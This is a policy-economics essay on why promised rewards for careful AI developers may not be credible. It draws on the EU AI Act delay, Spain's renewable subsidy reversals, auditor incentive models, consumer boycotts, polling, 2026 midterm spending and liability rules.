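Suppose a regulator gives developers two years to meet a safety standard. Some prepare and others wait. By the deadline, the careful firms have already done the work, so enforcing the rule would mainly take the other firms' products away from the hospitals and banks that use them. A regulator that considers only future harms and benefits may prefer to postpone the rule, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example prefers to build flood defences once people have built houses on the flood plain.

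Firms can anticipate this. Suppose preparing costs 10, and missing an enforced deadline costs 15 in fines, lost sales and rushed work. A firm that expects the regulator either to enforce the rule or to drop it should prepare only if the chance of enforcement is at least two thirds. A possible delay weakens the incentive to prepare by less. At an interest rate of 8 percent, postponing the spending by sixteen months saves only about 1, so preparing is worthwhile if the deadline has at least a one-in-six chance of holding. But each firm that waits adds to the disruption that enforcement would cause, which makes a delay more likely.

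The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gave firms until 2 August 2026 to meet its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Six days before that deadline, an amending law took effect. It postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery. Firms had some warning of a delay, because Sweden's prime minister had called in the first half of 2025 for a pause in the Act's rollout, according to Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025).

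A firm that was ready by July had paid for work that many of its rivals could put off for another 16 months. It keeps its test results and records, which some customers may want. But it loses the advantage it would have had if its rivals had faced the same costs, and it may have to redo part of the work because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The European Commission reasonably gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay, but firms that had prepared without them are still worse off because of it.

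### What the EU promised signatories of its code

The EU made a more direct offer to developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission told developers that signing would bring less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

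Two of the benefits have a basis in the AI Act. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply until the EU publishes formal standards, and the Commission must consider their commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The promise of less paperwork depends much more on how officials behave.

The Commission also offered to treat signatories' incomplete compliance as a good-faith effort during the first year. But it had no power to fine any general-purpose developer until August 2026, so Meta, which did not sign, was just as safe from fines that year. The offer gave signatories some reassurance and better relations with the regulator, but little protection that their rivals lacked. The other benefits will matter more now that the Commission can impose fines. A developer could judge their value by comparing how many questions the Commission sends to signatories and to Meta, and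 by checking whether it reduces any signatory's fine.

### The ratchet effect

A regulator that learns a firm can take precautions cheaply may then require more of them. Economists first studied this problem in Soviet factories, where managers who beat their production targets received higher targets the next year. Firms that expect such treatment hold back their performance, a response known as the ratchet effect.

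Suppose a developer has found a cheap way to test its models for dangerous abilities. If it uses the method openly in the first year, it gains 3 units from quicker approval. The regulator then sees that stricter testing is affordable and imposes new demands that cost the developer 5 units in the second year. A developer that expects this hides the method, because using it openly would lose it 2 units overall. It would use the method openly only if it thought the chance of stricter demands was below 60 percent. The regulator would do better to promise no new demands in the second year, if the developer believed the promise.

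In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole model a planner that can't commit to a firm's future incentives. The planner sets incentives for one period, learns about the firm from its output, and then sets new ones. In the first period, it can offer terms generous enough to make honesty worthwhile for the firm, or it can save money and learn less about the firm.

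Generous terms can also fail, as Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole show in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988). If the regulator pays enough up front to make an efficient firm reveal itself, an inefficient firm may pose as efficient, collect the payment and leave before the regulator imposes tougher terms. A careless developer could similarly make ambitious safety claims, enjoy a year of quick approvals, and withdraw its product when the regulator asked for more. Laffont and Tirole find that when firms' costs can take any value within a range, no first-period contract gets every firm to reveal its true costs.

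In 1994 Britain's electricity regulator, Stephen Littlechild, set new limits on what regional companies could charge. One of them, Northern Electric, then fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders more than £500 million. This showed how much money the companies had to spare, and in March 1995, weeks before the new limits were due to start, Littlechild announced that he would review them. He later ordered further price cuts. Customers benefited, but regulated companies learned that if they appeared to have money to spare, the regulator might tighten their limits again.

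The ratchet is weaker when the stricter rule applies to everyone. If the new demands cost the careful developer 5 but cost its rivals much more, it may win business from them. If that business added 4 in profit, the developer would end up 2 ahead and would have reason to show the regulator what it can do. This may help explain why, in 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like the one Anthropic had already published voluntarily.

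### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The ratchet can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, or from telling the government about them. In June 2026 Anthropic released two closely related models. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations, in collaboration with the US government, and released Fable 5 as a version it described as safe for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, according to Harris and Cho. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The department lifted the controls after 18 days.

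The government may have had good reason to worry, since Anthropic itself had limited access to an earlier Mythos model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the order treated the restricted model and the version with extra safeguards alike, so the extra safeguards did not benefit Anthropic during those 18 days. The president had ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models only ten days before the controls, which left little time to tell developers how to keep a model on sale. Developers will remember this when deciding how much to tell the government about their next models.

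### Cancelled policies

A new government can cancel a regulator's promise even if the regulator would have kept it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration soon replaced the government's purchasing rules for AI as well. The 2023 order had imposed duties rather than promised rewards, so developers lost no payment, but they could no longer expect their rivals to have to meet the same duties.

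Governments sometimes reverse their position on AI regulation without a change of leader. Kraus describes how France proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models and then, 18 months later, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Emmanuel Macron was president throughout, but France had since gained a promising AI company, Mistral. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a major AI law in 2024 and by the following summer supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

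In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which would have cancelled the promises of state governments. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but it gives developers a reason to wait before spending money to comply. A careful developer could still gain from a federal override if Congress replaced the state laws with one demanding national standard, which the 2025 proposal didn't include.

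### Spain's payments for renewable energy

Spain made a much more precise promise to investors in renewable energy, and the cost of breaking it is easier to measure. A 2007 decree let producers choose between a fixed price per unit of electricity, which rose every year with consumer prices, and a premium on top of the market price. For solar thermal plants, which make electricity from the sun's heat, the intended return was up to 8 percent with the fixed price and 7 to 11 percent with the premium, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025). Spain also promised in the decree that later reviews of the fixed prices would not affect plants already operating.

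Investors built far more solar plants than the government had planned. Consumers' bills did not cover the full cost of the electricity system, and by 2013, in the middle of Europe's debt crisis, it had run up a debt of roughly €26 billion. Spain cut the payments in stages:

- In 2010 it reduced payments to owners of solar panels.
- In 2012 it introduced a 7 percent tax on generators' revenues, which appears among the complaints in UNCTAD's *Cordoba Beheer and others v. Spain*, a United Nations record of one investor dispute. It also stopped subsidising the electricity that solar thermal plants produced with gas.
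- In February 2013 it linked the fixed prices to a lower index than consumer prices.
- In July 2013 it abolished the 2007 payments, including those to existing plants. The new payments aimed to give existing plants a return of 7.398 percent.

The new return looks only slightly lower than the old one, but officials calculated it before tax, using the costs of a standard plant over its whole life. An owner who had paid more than the standard cost, or had borrowed heavily because the old payments seemed safe, could lose much more than the difference between the two rates.

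Foreign investors sued Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets investors take governments to international arbitration. They lost the first case, about the 2010 cuts, as PV Tech's *First international lawsuit ruling in favour of Spain’s feed-in tariff cuts* (2016) reported. Later tribunals were much less forgiving of the 2013 overhaul. One awarded the US company NextEra €290.4 million because Spain had failed to protect the company's legitimate expectations, according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn* (2019).

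By June 2026 investors had won 29 awards against Spain, and Spain had paid one of them, according to Libertad Digital's *El Banco Mundial emite otra condena contra España* (2026). The latest award gave a group of German and Swiss investors €23.9 million of the €55.9 million they had claimed. The creditors say Spain still owes about €1.78 billion in compensation, or more than €2.3 billion with interest and costs.

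Investors have had to pursue Spanish property around the world. They have frozen about €250 million in Belgian bank accounts and are trying to seize the Utrecht building that houses Spain's cultural institute (La Región's *El Supremo de EEUU tumba el recurso de España* (2026)). In October 2026, seven years after the NextEra award, a Singapore court rejected Spain's appeal against recognition of the award in Singapore (El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026)). That same week, Spain won a case in Belgium that let it recover €75.7 million (Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026)). In November, investors were still asking an American appeals court to uphold other awards (Hanson's *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain* (2026)).

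The EU supports Spain's refusal to pay. Its highest court ruled in 2021 that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between an EU country and an investor from another EU country, and the European Commission treats paying such an award as illegal state aid. In 2024 both Spain and the EU gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Investors had relied on the treaty as an outside guarantee, but EU institutions weakened it after the investors had spent their money. Spanish investors could not use the treaty to bring claims against their own government, and Spain's courts upheld the cuts.

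Even so, breaking the promise seems to have cost Spain much less than it saved. When Spain announced its July 2013 reform, it expected electricity companies of all kinds to bear about €2.7 billion of the cost each year. Thirteen years later, the unpaid compensation is less than that yearly amount. Arbitration was a real threat, but too slow and too small to change the decision.

AI developers have weaker promises to rely on than these solar investors did. No government has set a price for a unit of safety, so a developer would struggle to prove its losses if a policy changed. Developers are less exposed to policy changes in one respect, because they can sell a model in another country, while a solar plant can't be moved.

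### Laws, licences and independent agencies

In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared how governments in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom tried to persuade companies to build telephone networks, which are as hard to move as solar plants. They concluded that investors need limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing those limits, and institutions such as independent courts to enforce them. In Jamaica, a commission with wide discretion over prices clashed with the private telephone company, which invested too little, and the government took the company over in 1975. After selling it in the 1980s, the government gave it a licence that fixed its return at 17.5 to 20 percent, and investment rose.

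The best way to make a promise hard to break depends on the country. Where one party controls the whole government and can easily pass laws, a licence that can't be changed without the company's consent is safer than a statute. In the United States, laws are hard to pass and just as hard to repeal, so a federal statute would protect a careful developer far better than an executive order. Statutes can still change quickly, however. Amending the EU's AI Act required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, yet they amended it within about eight months of the Commission's proposal.

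In *Credible Carbon Policy* (2003), Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash point out that a government wants cheap energy as well as lower emissions. Once companies have paid for low-carbon power stations, the government is tempted to cut the carbon price that made them worth building. They suggest taking the decision away from politicians and giving it to an independent agency, modelled on a central bank, that would put less weight on the price of energy. An agency for AI would similarly have to put more weight on keeping its promises than the government does.

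An agency's independence depends on the government respecting it. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Delegation also does little about the ratchet effect, because an agency that cares strongly about safety may be even quicker to tighten the rules when it learns that a firm can afford stricter ones. Fixing the standard for several years would help, provided that the agency does not follow Littlechild's example and reopen it.

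The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has none of these protections. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". No company can sue a rival that ignores the accord, or a government that later treats careful and careless signatories alike. The accord could still matter if the auditors publish their findings, because customers and legislators could then act on them. A developer that hired an auditor only because it expected a government reward would be taking a large risk.

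### When a rule should change

A government that could never revise its rules would govern AI badly. Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add most of the rules for general-purpose models later.

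Governments can change the terms for future work and still honour the original terms for work already done. When solar panels became cheaper, Spain had a good reason to pay less for new plants, but people who had already built plants still had the same loans to repay.

AI regulators can't always exempt existing products from new rules, because an old model may turn out to be dangerous. But they could withdraw the model and let the developer keep the reward for the safety work it did in good faith. With compensation of 2, the developer in the ratchet example could use its testing method openly and still break even after the regulator tightened the rules.

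A government could also announce in advance what evidence would lead it to change a rule, and ask an independent body to confirm that the evidence exists. Developers could then plan for the change. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether a government changed a rule because it learned something or because it gave in to pressure. The EU's delay fits both explanations, since the technical standards were late, but technology companies and the Trump administration had also lobbied against the rules.

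### Paying private regulators

Governments might keep up with AI more easily if they licensed private firms to check AI companies' safety. In *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), governments set safety targets, and AI companies must hire a private regulator to show that they meet them. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), calls these firms auditors. Both versions examine how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones.

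The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and a poor one never does, but being good costs an auditor 1 more than it can earn from its clients. A company that is caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. The companies compete in a race like the one in Han and colleagues' model, and they can see how good their auditor is before they choose how careful to be. Many therefore behave safely only when their auditor is good.

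The table compares three ways for the government to pay 1.2 when companies behave like this.

| Payment scheme | Good auditor's net result | Poor auditor's net result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pay only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Pay every auditor, but take the money back if an unsafe company slips through | 0.2 | 0 |

The second scheme discourages auditors from investing in better tools, although it seems the most efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies behave well under a good auditor, so the auditor catches nobody and loses money. Once auditors stop investing, the companies notice and unsafe behaviour returns. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still has nothing to catch.

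Bova and colleagues recommend the third scheme, which they call "Vigilant Incentives". It rewards good auditors for preventing unsafe behaviour as well as for finding it. In their simulations, many auditors become good ones. Some still grow complacent, though, and companies then start taking risks again.

The paper also compares this scheme with a government that inspects companies directly and is just as good at detection. The government is better at stopping unsafe behaviour where the danger is high, but it also slows companies down where the danger is low enough for speed to be worth the risk. In the low-danger case, auditors give up because they can't deter the companies and so can't keep their payments. This automatic withdrawal is attractive if nobody knows how dangerous AI is, but less so if an accident would hurt many people outside the company. In the journal version, excessive regulation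 stops being an important concern once those harms are large enough.

The scheme creates another promise that a government might break. A good auditor makes only 0.2, and the government can take back the whole 1.2 by claiming that the auditor missed something. If the chance of an unjustified claim is more than one in six, a good auditor expects to lose money and a poor one does better. Finance ministries may also object to paying auditors every year when nothing seems to go wrong, although that may be because the auditors are doing their job. Bova and colleagues assume that the government keeps paying and knows enough to recognise missed dangers. Continued payment would be more believable if the money came from an independent fund that held several years' worth and an appeals panel heard disputed claims.

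### Rules that let developers trust each other

Regulation can also help developers keep promises to each other. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), one company builds a general-purpose model and a second, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The first company brings the model to a certain level of safety, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

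In the simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With the revenue split equally, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety rule | Safety added by general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
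| General developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. The rule requires slightly less safety than the companies would have provided without it. Because the general developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the worst of them cuts safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule with this effect exists for a broad class of cases in which both companies share the work and the revenue.

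In the third row, both companies earn more under strict rules than under none. In principle, they could have agreed to this without regulation, each adding 0.5. But once the general developer had done its part, the specialist could raise its earnings from 0.25 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the general developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The general developer expects this and refuses. A legal minimum stops the specialist from backing out, so an earlier version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* calls regulation a commitment device and suggests that companies might ask for it.

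This works only if safer products bring in more revenue, so companies may have no reason to welcome rules on public safety.

Laufer and colleagues also assume that the government enforces whatever it announces. But a government might drop the specialist's minimum after the general developer has done its work. The general developer would then earn 0.125, compared with 0.25 if the minimum survives and 0.188 if there are no rules. It should support the rules only if it thinks the minimum has at least a 50 percent chance of surviving.

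The EU has come close to this situation. Its duties for general-purpose developers have applied since August 2025, while the postponed duties for high-risk systems fall largely on companies that build products for particular uses. The comparison is loose because many companies do both jobs and the two sets of duties cover different risks. In the example, dropping the specialist's rule leaves safety at 0.75, which is still better than the 0.5 the companies would reach without any rules. But the general developer is worse off than it would be without rules, while the specialist, which did half as much safety work, is better off.

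## What the public can offer through purchases and votes

A government has more reason to keep its promises to careful developers if voters would punish it for breaking them, so many of the rewards discussed so far depend partly on public opinion. But the public can't sign a contract that a court could enforce, as a company or ministry can, so developers would have no legal remedy if people lost interest in AI safety.

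Customers can leave a careless AI developer for a careful one, and voters can judge candidates on AI safety in successive elections. Campaign groups can keep records and raise money, so that politicians still face consequences after most people have forgotten what they did.

### Free-riding and fading attention

Suppose a million people use a careless developer's model. If enough of them leave, the developer will add a safeguard worth 50 to each of them. Each person who leaves gives up 5 in time and trouble, and has a one in a million chance of tipping the decision. A selfish user expects to gain only 0.00005 by leaving, far less than the 5 given up, and so does better to stay and hope that others leave. If everyone reasons this way, they all lose a safeguard worth 50 to save 5. Economists call this free-riding, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why it keeps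 large groups from acting on interests their members share.

Leaving makes sense for people who care about the other users, because it has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a total benefit of 50 million. That chance is worth 50 on average, ten times what they lose by leaving. Some people also enjoy taking part in a boycott or want their friends to see them do it. A developer can therefore expect some customers to leave, but it can't know in advance how many or for how long.

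Suppose a boycott costs the developer 10 in the first month, and a share f of each month's loss carries over to the next. The total loss is 10 / (1 − f). If half the loss carries over, the total is 20, and if nine tenths carries over, it is 100. A developer that would have to spend 50 to satisfy the boycotters should wait out the boycott that costs 20 but give in to the one that costs 100.

Some consumer campaigns fade much faster than that. In 2020 the head of Goya, an American food company, praised President Trump, prompting calls both to boycott the company and to buy more from it. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent but that the gain disappeared within three weeks. Changes in AI subscriptions could last longer, because subscribers who switch keep paying the new company until they cancel, while shoppers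 have to choose Goya again each time they buy food.

### The move from ChatGPT to Claude

Consumers had a chance to reward a developer on 27 February 2026, when the government punished Anthropic for keeping its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day, and calls to leave ChatGPT spread online. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States on 28 February and the most popular across all phones on 2 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

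The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. The table shows some of its US estimates, as reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Each figure is the change from the day before.

| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT removals | not given | +295% | not given |
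| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| Claude subscription revenue, in the app | +28% | +25% | not given |

The rise of 295 percent means that nearly four times as many people removed ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. We can't tell what share of users that was without the number of removals, and some of those people may have kept their accounts and used the website. The fall in downloads was modest, since Saturday's drop only cancelled Friday's rise, and Sunday's downloads were about 6 percent below Thursday's. Part of the fall in daily users may be an ordinary weekend dip, because Lee puts ChatGPT's US users only 2 percent below the previous week.

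Claude's gains were proportionally much larger. ChatGPT had 60 times as many phone users as Claude, so if 1 percent of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 percent. Consumers can therefore help a small, careful company far more easily than they can hurt a large rival.

The revenue estimate is the best evidence that people paid and didn't just download a free app. Together, the two daily rises in estimated revenue amount to a 60 percent increase. But this includes existing users who upgraded and leaves out subscriptions bought on the website, so it doesn't show how many new customers paid.

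Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, when Claude was still at the top of Apple's US chart and ChatGPT removals were still rising. Four days of data can't show whether the change lasted. A better test would be whether people who joined Claude that weekend were as likely to still be paying six months later as those who joined in January.

It is also hard to know how much of the rise was a reward for Anthropic's restrictions. Claude was 124th on Apple's chart on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, two days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Lee mentions another possible cause, a new feature that let people import another chatbot's memory of them into Claude. Days of news coverage also gave Anthropic free publicity, and some people probably joined because they disliked the Trump administration. Even downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute,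 rose 9 percent that Saturday, compared with an average daily rise of 2 percent over the previous month.

The backlash may still have changed OpenAI's behaviour. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract so that the government would not use its systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI may also have been responding to its employees, but if customers did influence the decision, they did so within days, much faster than a court or legislature could have acted.

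### What people tell pollsters

Polls find that large majorities support AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 US adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, 91 percent considered AI guardrails important and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

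These questions are more demanding than asking whether AI should be safe, because agreeing means accepting slower development. But slower development is a vague sacrifice, and people give up nothing by agreeing to it in a survey. In the privacy experiment with DVDs, almost everyone chose the more intrusive shop to save one euro. The polls were also about rules for the whole industry, so we can't tell from them how many people would pay a careful developer more, or vote against a politician they otherwise liked.

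How highly voters rank AI depends heavily on the question asked. EconoTimes reports the two October polls in the table below, and *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (Bolt, 2026) gives the exit-poll figures. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the last result, which Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave at a webinar.

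| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | What the figures measure | AI | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Share naming the issue among the most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Registered voters | Share rating the issue extremely important to their vote | 30% (building data centres) | Iran, 47% |
| National exit poll, November | Midterm voters | Share calling the issue a crucial or major factor | 56% (with data centres) | Cost of living, 89% |
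| Cygnal, after the election | Voters | What drove their vote | 1% | not given |

These results can all be true, since a voter can call AI a major factor along with ten other things. The last figure is probably the most informative for a politician, because a voter who cares mainly about prices may forgive a broken promise on AI. In *The Receipts*, Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick their top five issues, and 60 percent chose inflation and the cost of living. AI was not among the leading issues they reported.

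A small group can still decide a close race, because if 1 percent of voters move from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by 2 percentage points. But some of those who vote on AI may want fewer rules, and others would have chosen the same candidate anyway. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. They seem to want regulation without making it the main reason for their vote.

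### The 2026 midterm elections

Campaign groups can give a weakly held opinion more political weight. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First, which had significant funding from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

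Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, but the tracker it cites covered only House and Senate races, so it left out Leading the Future's spending on a governor's race.

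Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators may still conclude from the result that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, the architects of major AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

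In November two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). The national swing against Republicans, rather than the backlash against AI, could explain Graham's defeat. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump in which voters unhappy with the economy backed Democrats, and a Fortune tally cited by Stan shows that most Republicans supported by either AI network lost in the closest races.

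There were also few close races in which to look for an effect. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Local votes on data centres separate the issue from the candidates much better. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 ballot contests, and Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily as seeing little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But many voters were worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. A local ban also treats developers with good safety records no better than careless ones, so it gives developers no reason to spend more on making their models safe.

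### Campaign groups and their donors

Campaign groups can follow an issue for longer than most voters, but like a developer that spends money before its reward arrives, they may never get what they paid for. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. The group couldn't recover its money, though it could threaten to support an opponent next time.

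That threat depends on Leading the Future still having money. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees protested, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says it will spend in 2028. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stricter rules, has said it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This warning gives candidates a reason to turn down the industry's help if they believe Guardrails Alliance can afford to act on it.

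Anthropic's funding of Public First complicates the group's role as the public's representative. Anthropic would benefit from rules that impose the costs of safety on its rivals too, so it is partly paying for its own reward. That could make the support last longer, because a company with a direct stake is less likely to lose interest than the public is. But legislators can reasonably ask whether the rules Public First supports are best for the public or merely convenient for Anthropic.

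Even a lasting majority may not get the law it wants. Leading the Future's spokesman told NDTV Profit that AI regulation can't pass without 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A group that opposes new rules needs only enough allies to block them, so it can keep the law as it is even after losing popular support.

### Whether concern survives hard times

Public support would be a poor substitute for a contract if it disappeared in every recession. The main evidence comes from climate change, where people would also pay now for protection that mostly benefits others. Kahn and Kotchen's *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010) found that when unemployment rose in a US state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". The two effects were similar in size, according to The Monkey Cage's *Does Recession Crowd out Concerns about Global Warming?* (2010).

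A fall in searches could just mean that people already knew about the subject. But Kahn and Kotchen also found in national surveys that higher unemployment was associated with weaker belief that global warming was happening and less support for policies to limit it. In California, residents of counties with rising unemployment became less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue.

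Later researchers disagreed about the cause. *Public Opinion on Climate Change: Is There an Economy–Environment Tradeoff?* (2017), by Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz, followed the same Americans between 2008 and 2011 and found little evidence that local economic conditions explained the fall in concern. It suggested that people were more likely to be following changes in what political leaders said. A review, *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, supports the link with recessions and reports that environmental concern has followed the business cycle since the 1970s. It also finds that a person's own job status and income matter much less, which suggests that people respond to the state of the economy even when they haven't lost their jobs.

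Voters may keep a law even after they lose interest in the problem it addresses. In *Caring less about climate change*, Kahn and Kotchen pointed to a California ballot proposal to suspend the state's climate law until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent. Californians rejected the proposal by a wide margin in November 2010, even though unemployment was above 12 percent. The law's supporters only had to defend an existing law, which is easier than getting a distracted public to demand a new one. Careful developers could therefore gain more from a law passed while people are worried about AI than from the worry itself.

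AI might also differ from climate change because people could blame it for job losses during a recession, which could increase support for regulating the industry. But workers who had lost their jobs would probably ask for limits on automation or help finding new work, and neither would reward a developer for making its models harder to use in a cyberattack.

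## Liability rules, safe harbours and insurance

People who lose money because of a careless AI developer usually still want it back, even if voters have lost interest in AI safety and regulators have become lenient. Liability law lets them recover it through the courts. It mainly penalises careless developers, but avoiding a penalty is worth as much to a careful developer as receiving a reward of the same size.

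Liability is more credible than most promised rewards because the victim, who enforces it, gains by doing so. The buyer in the worked example gained 15 by defaulting, whereas the victim of a harm worth 100 gains up to 100 by suing. The court then judges what the developer did, and customers who would now rather keep the product cheap have no say in the verdict. Victims need not be customers, so liability is also one of the few ways to make a developer pay for neglecting public safety.

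### When the firm can't pay

Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Either rule can make a rich firm careful, but the two rules differ in their effect on a judgment-proof firm, one whose assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Steven Shavell analysed such firms in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

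Suppose an accident would cause harm of 100, and taking care costs 0.8 and cuts the probability of an accident from 5 percent to 3 percent. Care then reduces expected harm by 2, so it is worth its cost to society. The table shows what the firm gains.

| Rule and what the firm can pay | Expected payment if careless | Expected payment if careful | Saved by care | Worth 0.8 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
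| Strict liability, firm can pay 100 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Strict liability, firm can pay 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Negligence, firm can pay 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

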